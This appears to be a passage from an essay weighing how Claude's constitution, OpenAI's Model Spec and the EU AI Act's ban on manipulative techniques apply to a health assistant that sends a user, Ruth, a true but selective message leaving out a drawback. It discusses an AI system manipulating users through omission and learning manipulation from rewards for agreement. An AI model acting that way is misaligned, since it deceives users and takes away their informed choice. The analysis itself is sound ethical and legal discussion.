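The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses or creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

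As written, this covers the message that leaves out the anxiety, because it gives Ruth a false impression of what keeping a record is like. The part about disclosure is also close to the Kantian test. But these honesty rules concern what Claude itself sincerely says. If the company's staff ask Claude to draft a dozen advertising messages and a separate program picks the winner, each draft could be acceptable on its own, and the selection would happen outside Claude.

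The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by selective emphasis or concealing relevant facts. Ruth's assistant is serving the company's agenda, so that rule might not apply. A separate honesty rule fits better, since it counted deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying. But this rule was a default, so a company building on OpenAI's models could override it with its own instructions.

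Both documents describe how a model should behave, and a model can fail to follow them. They also apply only to the companies that wrote them. A health company could build its assistant on a freely available model instead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their method made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

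The selective message might meet the first two conditions. Ruth would have decided differently if she had known about the anxiety, and the company's system left it out for that reason. Lawyers could still argue about whether a true message is a manipulative technique. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which it expects to be transparent and to give people relevant and accurate information. The Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it, and a reward for agreement could cause this.

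The condition about harm is the main obstacle. A few weeks of worry about blood pressure probably isn't significant harm in the legal sense, although an anxiety disorder might be. The Act allows for harm that accumulates over time, but it doesn't treat the loss of an informed choice as a significant harm in itself. If the record turned out to be good for Ruth, the company probably wouldn't have violated this article by hiding the drawback from her. She could still object, on Kantian grounds, that she never had a chance to weigh the drawback.
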